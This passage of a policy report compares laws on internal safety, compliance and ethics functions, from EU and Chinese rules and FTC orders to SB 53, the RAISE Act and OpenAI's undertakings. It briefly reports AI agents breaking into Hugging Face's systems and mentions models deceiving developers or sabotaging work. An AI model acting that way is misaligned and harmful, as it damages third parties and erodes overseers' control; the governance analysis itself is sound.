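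The change to the risk assessment could matter more for safety. The draft required researchers to consider how people might misuse or abuse their technology. The final text requires them to assess only the risks from its expected use and to include a plan to prevent and monitor ethical risks. A committee could still ask about misuse, such as someone using a model to write malicious software, but researchers no longer have an explicit duty to cover it in their application.

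Some of the best-known AI products may also avoid the second review, by outside experts. A generative AI service or recommendation algorithm may be exempt if it must already go through a government registration or approval that covers ethics. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2026) explained that the exemption reduces the burden on companies. Whether it weakens scrutiny depends on how carefully registration officials examine ethics.

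### Do the committees work?

There is little evidence on how the Chinese committees perform, and the best available assessment is unfavourable. Zhao Jingwu, a law scholar at Beihang University, wrote that ethics reviews in China are often a formality and sometimes exist only on paper. In *Model Classification and System Connection of Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Ethics Review System* (2025), he blames unclear rules about what committees should review and by what standard. He would make committees compulsory only in sensitive fields and use their findings alongside security assessments. His criticism predates the 2026 measures, which specify in more detail what a committee should look for in an AI project.

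SenseTime, a Chinese company known for facial recognition, had an ethics committee before the 2023 measures took effect. Zhang Wang, a vice-president, chairs it, according to a booklet by SenseTime (2025). A vice-president can probably get other managers to listen, but the measures do not stop a company from appointing a chair who benefits from the projects under review. In the booklet, Zhang describes the committee as supporting managers in making responsible judgements, which sounds more like advice than control. The booklet is promotional, so it is a poor guide to how often the committee refuses anything.

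Chinese organisations must register their ethics committees on a national platform within 30 days of creating them and submit a report on each committee's work by the end of March each year. Those reports could show how many projects committees rejected and why, if the government published them in a consistent form. Checking them would be a large task. *Building the Capacity of Innovation Entities to Govern Science and Technology Ethics* (Xia, Wang and Ge, 2026) reports that China has about 504,000 companies officially classed as high-tech. Most of these companies do not develop AI, but even a small fraction of the total would produce thousands of reports a year.

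The AI measures are also new. In May 2026, the ministry began a pilot programme in provinces that host national test zones for AI, to work out how reviews and service centres should operate, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). If other provinces start later, researchers could compare companies in the two groups, although the pilot provinces probably already have more advanced AI industries.

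### Facebook's privacy committee

The United States has no general law requiring large technology companies to have a privacy or ethics office. The FTC can demand one when it settles a case with a company, which must then obey the order, usually for 20 years.

In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated a 2012 order by misleading users about their control over their data. The new order required a privacy committee of independent directors on Facebook's board. A separate independent committee nominates the members, and removing one takes a supermajority. These rules were meant to limit the power of Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who holds most of the shareholders' votes.

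The order also required compliance officers to run the privacy programme. Only the privacy committee can approve or remove them, which protects them better than Article 41 protects a compliance head, whose job may depend on executives they have criticised. Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must each certify every quarter that the programme meets the order's requirements, and they face personal civil and criminal penalties for false certification.

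An outside assessor examines Facebook's privacy programme every two years. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, who must gather evidence independently and not rely mainly on what managers claim. These rules were a response to what happened under the 2012 order, which had also required outside assessments. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective between early 2015 and early 2017, a period in which Facebook learned that a researcher had passed data on millions of users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. FTI's assessment of X under Article 41 relied largely on X's written answers, its internal documents and interviews with its staff. The FTC no longer considers that method sufficient for Facebook.

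Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, argued that it did not change Facebook's business model and let the company decide how much privacy was appropriate, as long as it documented the decision. Waldman's criticism of privacy work as a performance is essentially the same.

The order led the company, now called Meta, to put more money and staff into privacy. By early 2023, Meta said it had spent $5.5 billion on its privacy programme and had more than 3,000 people working mainly on privacy, up from a few hundred in 2019. Few other requirements have led to an internal office on that scale. The benefit to users is less clear. In May 2023, the FTC said the outside assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the programme, and it proposed to stop Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the programme complied.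 Meta called the proposal a political stunt and challenged it in court.

The office's large budget and strong formal independence did not satisfy the regulator, though a programme with 3,000 staff and some gaps may still be much better than what came before. The order leaves Meta some freedom over how it carries out the reviews, and in 2025 the company planned to automate most of its risk assessments.

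### Twitter after its privacy leaders resigned

Twitter lost the people responsible for a privacy and security programme that the FTC had ordered it to keep. In May 2022, the company agreed to pay $150 million for using phone numbers and email addresses to target advertisements after telling users it wanted them for security. This violated a 2011 order. A new order required Twitter to maintain the programme, put qualified employees in charge of it, assess the risks of new products before launch and undergo regular outside assessments.

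The older order already required a security programme, but this was apparently not enough. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's head of security until it dismissed him in January 2022, told US authorities that the company had never complied with the order. Twitter disputed his account.

In November 2022, about two weeks after Musk took over Twitter and amid mass layoffs, the company's chief privacy, information security and compliance officers all resigned. A company lawyer warned colleagues in an internal message that engineers would have to certify their own work's compliance with the company's FTC order.

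The order could not force the three leaders to stay, but it gave the FTC a reason to act at once. Without it, the agency would first have needed grounds for a new investigation. The FTC said it was following events "with deep concern" and that no chief executive was above the law. Over the following months, it sent Twitter more than a dozen letters demanding information about matters such as staffing, new products and access to internal systems, and it questioned former employees under oath.

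In a letter to Congress in February 2024, the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, described one result. In December 2022, Musk had told staff to give several outside writers unlimited access to Twitter's systems. Long-serving security employees intervened because they worried that this would expose users' private information and violate the order. The writers never got direct access, and employees searched the systems for them instead.

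This account is unusually good evidence that a legal requirement can change a company's decision, because it identifies the instruction, the staff who resisted it and what happened instead. It also agrees with what practitioners told interviewers about the value of a law they can cite. But it comes from the regulator, which had an interest in showing that its order worked, although its staff had taken testimony from former employees. The safeguard also depended on a few experienced people who remained after the dismissals, and a year later there might have been nobody left who knew what the order required.

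Critics saw the FTC's actions as harassment. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee objected to the number and breadth of its demands, which included the names of journalists with access to Twitter's records. In 2023, X asked a federal court to end or change the order and to block the FTC from questioning Musk, alleging that the agency had pressed the outside assessor to reach negative conclusions. The court rejected the request that November. The dispute illustrates a risk of giving a regulator close oversight of a company's internal offices, because the company and its supporters can portray even justified questions as political. An agency could also abuse that power.

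### How the requirements differ

| | EU: Article 41 | China: ethics committees | US: FTC orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly users in the EU | Organisations whose AI research is ethically sensitive | A company that has settled a case with the FTC |
| What they must have | A compliance function with an independent head | A committee of at least seven, including outsiders | Facebook: a board committee and compliance officers. Twitter: qualified employees in charge |
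| Power over products | To warn the management body | To reject, suspend or end a project | To review privacy risks before launch |
| Who checks | An outside auditor every year, and the European Commission | Government departments, using registrations and annual reports; outside experts for some projects | An outside assessor, and the FTC |
| What a breach can cost | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Penalties under several other laws | Civil penalties; at Facebook, also personal liability for false certificates |

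China gives its committees the strongest formal power, but the public learns almost nothing about how they use it. The EU's system is more open. Anyone can read the auditors' opinion of X's compliance function, including their doubts about it, while no comparable document exists for SenseTime's committee. But the EU's compliance officers cannot stop anything themselves. An AI developer's safety staff could have a similar problem if a law gave them a duty to prevent harm without power over releases.

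The FTC's order against Facebook has the strongest checks on individuals. Requiring a chief executive to certify a programme personally gives them a reason to ask whether it works, which a fine on the company may not. But the FTC imposed these protections only after a company had broken an earlier order, seven years after that order in Facebook's case and 11 years after it in Twitter's. The protections cover privacy and security, so a similar order would not necessarily help staff who were worried about a chatbot's effect on vulnerable users.

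The penalties differ in size and certainty. Both American cases ended in payments, and the $5 billion Facebook paid was about 9% of its 2018 revenue, more than the EU's maximum of 6%. The EU could still impose a very large fine for a weak compliance function, but the one fine in KPMG's study concerned other parts of the law. China's AI measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws. A company that mishandled personal data could face heavy penalties under one of those laws, but it is less clear what would happen to a company whose only offence was having no committee, or having one that approved everything.

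For AI, the largest gap in these rules is which companies they cover. A developer could train one of the world's most capable models without being subject to any of them if it ran no very large platform in the EU, did no research in China and had never settled a case with the FTC.

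## What do the laws on frontier AI require inside the company?

None of the main laws on frontier AI in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to keep a separate safety team. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, because developers that sign it commit to making people responsible for risk at every level of the company and to funding their work. California requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety rules, but lets them choose most of the content. OpenAI has promised two state attorneys general that it will keep a committee with the power to stop a release.

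### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. These companies must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for developers' staff by Kodama and Chen (2026), explains that the duties apply to any model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, unless the EU's AI Office grants an exemption. A company could meet these duties with any internal structure that got the work done.

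The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the organisation in much more detail. Independent experts drafted the Code to help companies comply with the Act, and signing it is voluntary. One of the chapter's ten commitments covers who is responsible for risk. The table shows an arrangement that is sufficient for large companies under the Code, beside the matching part of the three lines model.

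| Responsibility | Who holds it | Three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee or another independent body | The board |
| Managing the risks | Executives who run research or products | First line |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who runs neither research nor products | Second line |
| Checking that the whole system is adequate | For example, the head of internal audit | Third line |

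The strictest condition applies to the monitoring executive, who "must not also be responsible for" activities that create the risk. At OpenAI, the head of safety reports to a vice president of research and safety, who could not meet this condition. OpenAI would need to choose a different executive for the monitoring role or convince the AI Office that another structure was suitable, which the Code allows.

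Signatories also commit to giving the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. Listing each resource helps, because OpenAI's Superalignment team had only a vague public promise of computing power. But the Code sets no amounts. It requires only what is "appropriate for the systemic risks", so a regulator would have to show that a particular budget was too small.

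Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days to test a model before release. Some of OpenAI's testers reportedly had less than a week in 2025.

The Code is weakest on risk culture. It lists signs of a healthy culture, such as staff who feel able to challenge decisions, pay and independence that discourage excessive risk-taking, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. Kodama and Chen describe non-retaliation as a commitment, whereas CSIS treats the whole list as examples. CSIS's reading fits the wording better, because the Code introduces the list as "examples of indicators".

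Each signatory must describe in its safety framework how it has divided these responsibilities. When it updates the framework, it must record how and why, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year, it must review whether it has followed the framework and explain any lapses. The AI Office can ask for records of "key decisions" about risk. This could prevent a repeat of what happened in the audit of X, when the company supplied almost nothing about its management's decisions. The public may see only a summary of the framework.

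### Who signed and what the Commission can enforce

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The list includes no major Chinese developer.

Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). It still has to obey the Act, but must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information. A developer that refuses to sign therefore doesn't have to follow the Code's exact wording on responsibility, but it still has to explain its own arrangements.

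The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions with the company (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

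The first major test of these powers is likely to concern AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations in December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these cases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, and one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. Signatories to the Code, by contrast, are expected to manage risks during development. If the narrower reading prevails, the Commission will find it harder to enforce rules about the period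 before a release, when a safety team can change the most.

### California's published promises

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, which is ten times the EU's threshold.

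It is unclear which companies the law covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* claims that no current model reaches the law's training-compute threshold, yet estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates that three models exceed the threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Outsiders have to estimate training compute, and the law also counts models that a company has only started to train.

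AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. One of them, "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes", is the closest the law comes to requiring a team. A company could meet this requirement by describing a large independent safety department, a committee, or one manager with a checklist.

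The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.005% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million.

A company can also change its framework, but if the change is a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define that term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so a company might decide that merging its safety team into research is too minor to announce.

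### Can a company promise almost nothing?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 would be inadequate as a national standard. The group says a company could announce under the law that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that had made a stronger promise could drop it by publishing an updated policy, and a company that found a catastrophic risk in a model already in use would have no duty to reduce it.

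The group also objects that nobody regularly checks whether companies keep their promises. The attorney general has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and his own suspicions.

Supporters reply that companies were already making safety promises and that SB 53 gives those promises legal force. Brookings describes the law as a change from self-regulation to duties with penalties. OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team carried no legal penalty, but if a large developer put the same promise in its framework today and broke it, California could sue the developer.

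Another defence is that lawmakers do not yet know which safety practices work. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and 12 co-authors (2026), argues that companies should design and disclose their own practices while governments check their claims and gather evidence for later laws. It acknowledges that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating those claims. Ziosi was also a vice-chair of the group that drafted the EU Code, which takes a more demanding approach.

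The reply is convincing for promises that companies choose to make, but it does not address the complaint that those promises may be very weak. Legal liability could weaken them further, since it gives a company's lawyers a reason to replace "a team of 50 will test every model" with "qualified staff will conduct appropriate tests". The EU Code limits this for companies that have signed it, because it requires a framework that is at least "state-of-the-art". A developer could still publish a vaguer document in California than the one it gives the AI Office.

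SB 53 had an early test in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Because the law requires a company to follow its own safety document, such a dispute can depend on what a loosely worded sentence in that document means.

Another gap is that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's reporting duty mainly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The EU Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

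In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. No court has ruled on these allegations yet. If Bonta wins, general laws about unsafe and misleading conduct may put more pressure on companies to staff their safety work than SB 53 does.

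### Protection for staff who speak up

SB 53 specifically protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

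If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can also order temporary protection while the case continues.

Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, send anyone who uses it a monthly update on what the company has done, and inform officers and directors of the reports at least once a quarter. This could help safety staff whose manager also runs research, because their concerns would reach the board without the manager's approval.

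Late amendments narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's whistleblower protections, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). An engineer on a product team might notice a serious danger but not qualify, because they don't count as responsible for assessing it. An older state law would still give the engineer some protection, since it covers all California employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a legal violation. The gap is widest when dangerous conduct is legal, as much of it still is under SB 53. Critics cited in Wharton's *SB 53* fear that such a high bar for protection could discourage people from coming forward.

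Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code mentions conversations with outside evaluators. SB 53 covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues who have authority to investigate and are responsible for safety risks. The Code refers to reports to "competent authorities". Tomek Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR, a private non-profit that fits none of these categories. The provisions would therefore not clearly protect an employee in his position, even one who was right about the risk.

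EU law gives stronger rights to some staff. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblowing directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but only if EU law governs their employment contracts, according to Kodama and Chen. Most employees in San Francisco would not qualify.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

Newsom vetoed a tougher California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required safety protocols before training, independent audits, the ability to shut a model down, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to Wharton. It would also have made developers name senior staff responsible for compliance. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. After the Hugging Face break-in, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing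 the narrower law had been a mistake.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became less strict before it was enacted. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much closer to California's SB 53, but it requires more detailed frameworks. Companies must also report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

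Legislators also removed RAISE's protections for whistleblowers, and CSIS calls the removal a missed opportunity. New York's general labour law still protects employees who report legal violations or serious dangers to the public, but RAISE does not require a special reporting channel for safety staff.

Three states have now enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois's law, SB 315, requires independent evaluation, which legislators in California and New York considered and then dropped. An evaluator could notice if a company no longer had anyone who could answer technical questions.

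Congress had not passed such a law by June 2026, when CSIS's analysis ended. In March, the White House recommended light national legislation that would override state laws on AI. An executive order in June created a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal law could remove California's duties without replacing them with similar ones.

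### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI has obligations that no other developer has, because it began as a charity. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, can act to protect charitable assets. They agreed not to oppose the reorganisation after OpenAI accepted conditions, which appear in Delaware's statement of no objection and California's memorandum of understanding.

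The conditions keep the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can review how OpenAI develops and releases models, require measures to reduce risks, and stop a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. At the time of the agreement, its other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, although he is allowed to observe the company's board meetings. The other three sat on both boards, so only Kolter was clearly separate from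 the directors responsible for the business.

This veto is stronger than any power in SB 53, which doesn't give anyone inside a company the right to stop a release. But if the safety team were weaker, the committee's part-time directors would have less evidence to justify using it. OpenAI's statements about its August 2026 pause do not make clear whether the committee was involved.

Critics doubt that the agreement protects the foundation's purpose. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit the agreement because of new evidence from a trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Bonta's November lawsuit is against both the company and the foundation, whose committee is supposed to prevent such incidents.

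### Could a developer dissolve its safety team tomorrow?

Suppose a large developer has a separate safety team of 100 people. It could move all of them into research and product groups, or dismiss 80 and spread the other 20 across the company. The table shows how each set of rules would apply to these two decisions.

| Rules | Moves all 100 | Dismisses 80 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Allowed if responsibilities stay clear and staff keep enough independence | A breach if the remaining resources are not "appropriate" |
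| SB 53 | Allowed unless the framework promises a separate team | Allowed unless the company can no longer do what its framework promises |
| RAISE, from 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably allowed, but independent evaluation continues | Probably allowed, but independent evaluation continues |
| OpenAI's undertakings | Allowed if the committee keeps its powers | Probably allowed, but the committee could demand safeguards or stop a release |

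Moving the team would be legal almost everywhere if the company updated its documents. Establishing whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which is disputed, would therefore probably not settle whether it had broken any of these rules.

Dismissing most of the staff would be riskier for a signatory of the EU Code, but the company could still argue that automated tests had replaced them, as OpenAI did when it shortened its testing. To assess that claim, the AI Office would need to know what the old team had found and what the new arrangement missed. It could demand documents and test the model itself, but it might not have a reason to do so until something went wrong.

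In California, the outcome would depend on what the company had written in its framework. If it had promised that a dedicated team would test every model, it would break the law by releasing one without that team's tests. It could avoid this by rewriting the framework first, and the public might not learn of the change for up to 30 days. If it had promised only "appropriate internal review", it might not have to change the framework at all.

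Dissolving the team could also reduce the number of people with special whistleblower protection under SB 53. The law protects staff according to their responsibilities, so a safety researcher who moved to a product group would keep the protection only if the job still included assessing serious risks. If the company gave that responsibility to just five managers, the other former team members would rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

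## How could a requirement be written, and what are the objections to it?

A legislature could require a safety team, a named officer, a set of internal functions or only a result, such as a limit on risk. A rule about a team is the easiest to check, but a company can satisfy it without changing how it makes decisions. The main American proposals of 2026 combine published safety frameworks with outside checks and do not require a team. Outside checks work poorly if nobody inside the company can answer an examiner's questions or fix the problems the examiner finds.

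### Which companies should it cover?

California's SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A revenue test leaves out a company that has plenty of money from investors but no product to sell. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, calls this the "Ilya loophole" after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion.

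The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, sets no minimum revenue for its basic reporting duties and adds heavier duties for larger companies. Anthropic proposed its own thresholds to Congress in June, according to Quartz (2026). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses a company's spending on training as a criterion.

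| Proposal | Calculations used to train a model | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | More than 10²⁶ | No minimum |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | More than 10²⁶ | $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | More than 10²⁶ | $5 billion in revenue plus $10 billion in AI development spending |
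| Anthropic | More than 10²⁵ | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in AI research spending |
| ARI | At least 10²⁶ | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year |

A spending test needs a careful definition because a company can record the same cost in several ways. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill published by the U.S. House of Representatives, counts money spent on developing AI regardless of how the company accounts for it.

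Thresholds based on computing power become less accurate as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing power. ARI would have the regulator review the threshold on a fixed schedule. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge could only raise it, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, would let a regulator extend the rules to individual developers that had used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ calculations, much as the US Federal Reserve may impose stricter rules on some medium-sized banks. This would cover an efficient but dangerous model, but small developers could not be sure which rules applied to them.

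The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulation should address a developer's activities as a whole, including those not tied to a particular model, such as guarding secret algorithms and watching for sabotage by insiders. This approach suits a staffing rule, because a safety team usually works on many models and remains when the company replaces one of them.

None of these thresholds would cover an ordinary employer that uses AI to choose whom to interview. A law meant to create responsible-AI teams in such companies would need a test based on how they use AI, like the EU's test for which organisations must have a data protection officer.

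### A team, an officer, a function or a result?

Requiring a team makes it harder for a company to dissolve one quietly. But it could also push companies to separate specialists from engineers when the two would work better together.

Naming an officer costs less than setting up a team and gives directors and regulators one person to question. ARI would require each developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework. The law should require a person's name, because a company might otherwise list only a category of staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 75% for clearly defined risk owners, although Microsoft's framework refers only to executive officers responsible for AI governance "or their delegates".

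A safety officer without staff or authority may take the blame for other people's decisions. Schuett would leave ultimate responsibility for risk with the executives who run research or products, and advises against splitting it between several of them. On that view, the safety officer should challenge those executives without relieving them of responsibility.

A law could also list jobs that must be done and let the company decide how to organize them. The most developed proposal of this kind concerns internal audit. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that auditors could notice when a developer has skipped a test or let the people who built a model interpret the test results. They would also give the board information that had not passed through executives. Some of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 reportedly felt that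 he had withheld information, although Schuett cautions that nobody can tell whether internal auditors would have changed the outcome. Employees could also take concerns to the auditors without sending dangerous secrets outside the company.

But internal auditors check other people's safety work, so a company could comply with a law that required only auditors while doing very little safety work.

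The last option is to regulate the result. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a rule requiring a company to keep the existential risk from its work below a limit, such as 1% a month, as estimated by several outside assessors. The company could choose any structure that kept the risk low. But nobody can observe a 1% monthly risk, and the group expects companies to press assessors for low estimates. It also suggests that assessors would need to see robust internal governance before they could trust a company to follow its emergency plans, so somebody would still have to judge how the company organises its safety work.

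### Independence and the power to stop a release

In Schuett's model company, the chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, while the head of internal audit reports to the board's audit committee. These reporting lines cost almost nothing, but part-time directors may not have the time or knowledge to use them. A law could also let only independent directors dismiss the head of safety, as the FTC's order does for Facebook's compliance officers. This would make it harder to replace someone who was bad at the job, and would offer little protection if the founder had chosen the directors.

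More junior staff need protection too. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act banned retaliation against whistleblowers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The bill introduced in July has no such ban, but it lets members of the public, including employees, report incidents confidentially. ARI would put whistleblower protection in the law. A law should also protect routine conversations with outside evaluators, which neither SB 53 nor the EU Code mentions.

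Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when safety staff object to a release. They could give the staff a right to be heard, require executives to record their reasons for overruling them, let the staff delay a release until directors decide, or give them a veto. Recording reasons takes little effort and helps later investigations, but a determined executive can still go ahead with the release. A veto would prevent that, but it would give a few unelected employees control over a company's main product, and they could be wrong too.

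A temporary delay is a reasonable compromise. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite a rough figure of one major model release every 110 days. A developer that kept to that pace would release about three models a year, so a ten-day wait before each release would add up to about a month of delay a year. That is a serious delay in a close race, but much less serious than an open-ended veto.

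ARI's proposal goes further than a fixed delay. Each developer's framework would have to state the conditions for stopping development or release, and work would stop during any dispute over whether a safeguard was good enough. This would give anyone who can start a dispute a good deal of power, so the rule would need a deadline and someone to make the final decision.

### How much should a company have to spend?

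The best-known figure comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023). They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, which they described as comparable to funding for AI's capabilities. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, and argued that larger models would probably not solve the problems by themselves. They presented the one-third figure as an appeal rather than a proposed law. It covers a broad range of work, from understanding how models reason to reducing bias and defending society against misuse.

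The AI Futures Project proposes a law requiring developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety research. The minimum would start at about 5%, and the government would later raise it to perhaps 25%. The main difficulty is stopping companies from relabelling ordinary research as safety research. Much research serves both purposes. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it safer and easier to sell. An inspector also knows less about the research than the company does.

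The group's solution is to make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used the safety share to improve its products would then pay for all the work, and its competitors would get the benefit. Outside auditors would approve exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. But researchers might avoid working on the company's newest models in case they had to publish secrets, and their results would then be less useful. The group wants to start the safety share at 5% because little would be lost even if companies wasted all of it.

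*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) suggests that the timing of safety research also matters. The model starts with a developer that uses 50% of its computing power to improve its AI, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research, and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the developer takes computing power from customers and raises the safety share to about 15% throughout, the chance falls to about 58%. Raising the safety share to about 26% early on and returning it to 5% later imposes the same overall loss on customers but lowers the chance to about 52%, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the later danger.

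These percentages depend on assumed risks and are not forecasts. Still, comparing them gives reason to doubt that one fixed quota would be best at every stage. Gan also shows that taking the computing power from customers leaves the pace of development unchanged, while taking it from research slows development and gives safety researchers more time. A law that set only the safety share would let the company choose which to take it from.

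IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends incentives rather than a permanent quota. If the automation of AI research passed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move resources from that work to safety research or to wider use of existing AI. This avoids spending money before there is a clear need, but a company cannot hire and train a good team within a week of crossing the threshold.

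A quota also does not guarantee that a company has a team. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, a company could donate the computing power to outside non-profits. That might produce excellent research while leaving nobody inside the company to question a launch.

### Who checks, and what can they see?

Gomez and colleagues compare audits of a company's governance, its technical systems (such as access controls and monitoring) and its models. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay accurate the longest because committees and reporting lines change slowly. But they can miss serious technical failures. In 2017, the credit bureau Equifax had documented policies for handling security incidents, but attackers got in through a known weakness it had not fixed. Model audits give the most direct information about danger, but they need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly.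 To find out whether a safety team was working, an inspector would need to read its charter, follow some of its warnings through the company and repeat some of its tests.

This requires access to sensitive material, which thieves could also use. A company can reduce the risk by employing its own auditors, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal head of audit bring in outside specialists and limit what each can see. A drawback is that the specialists may check less of the evidence themselves. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence.

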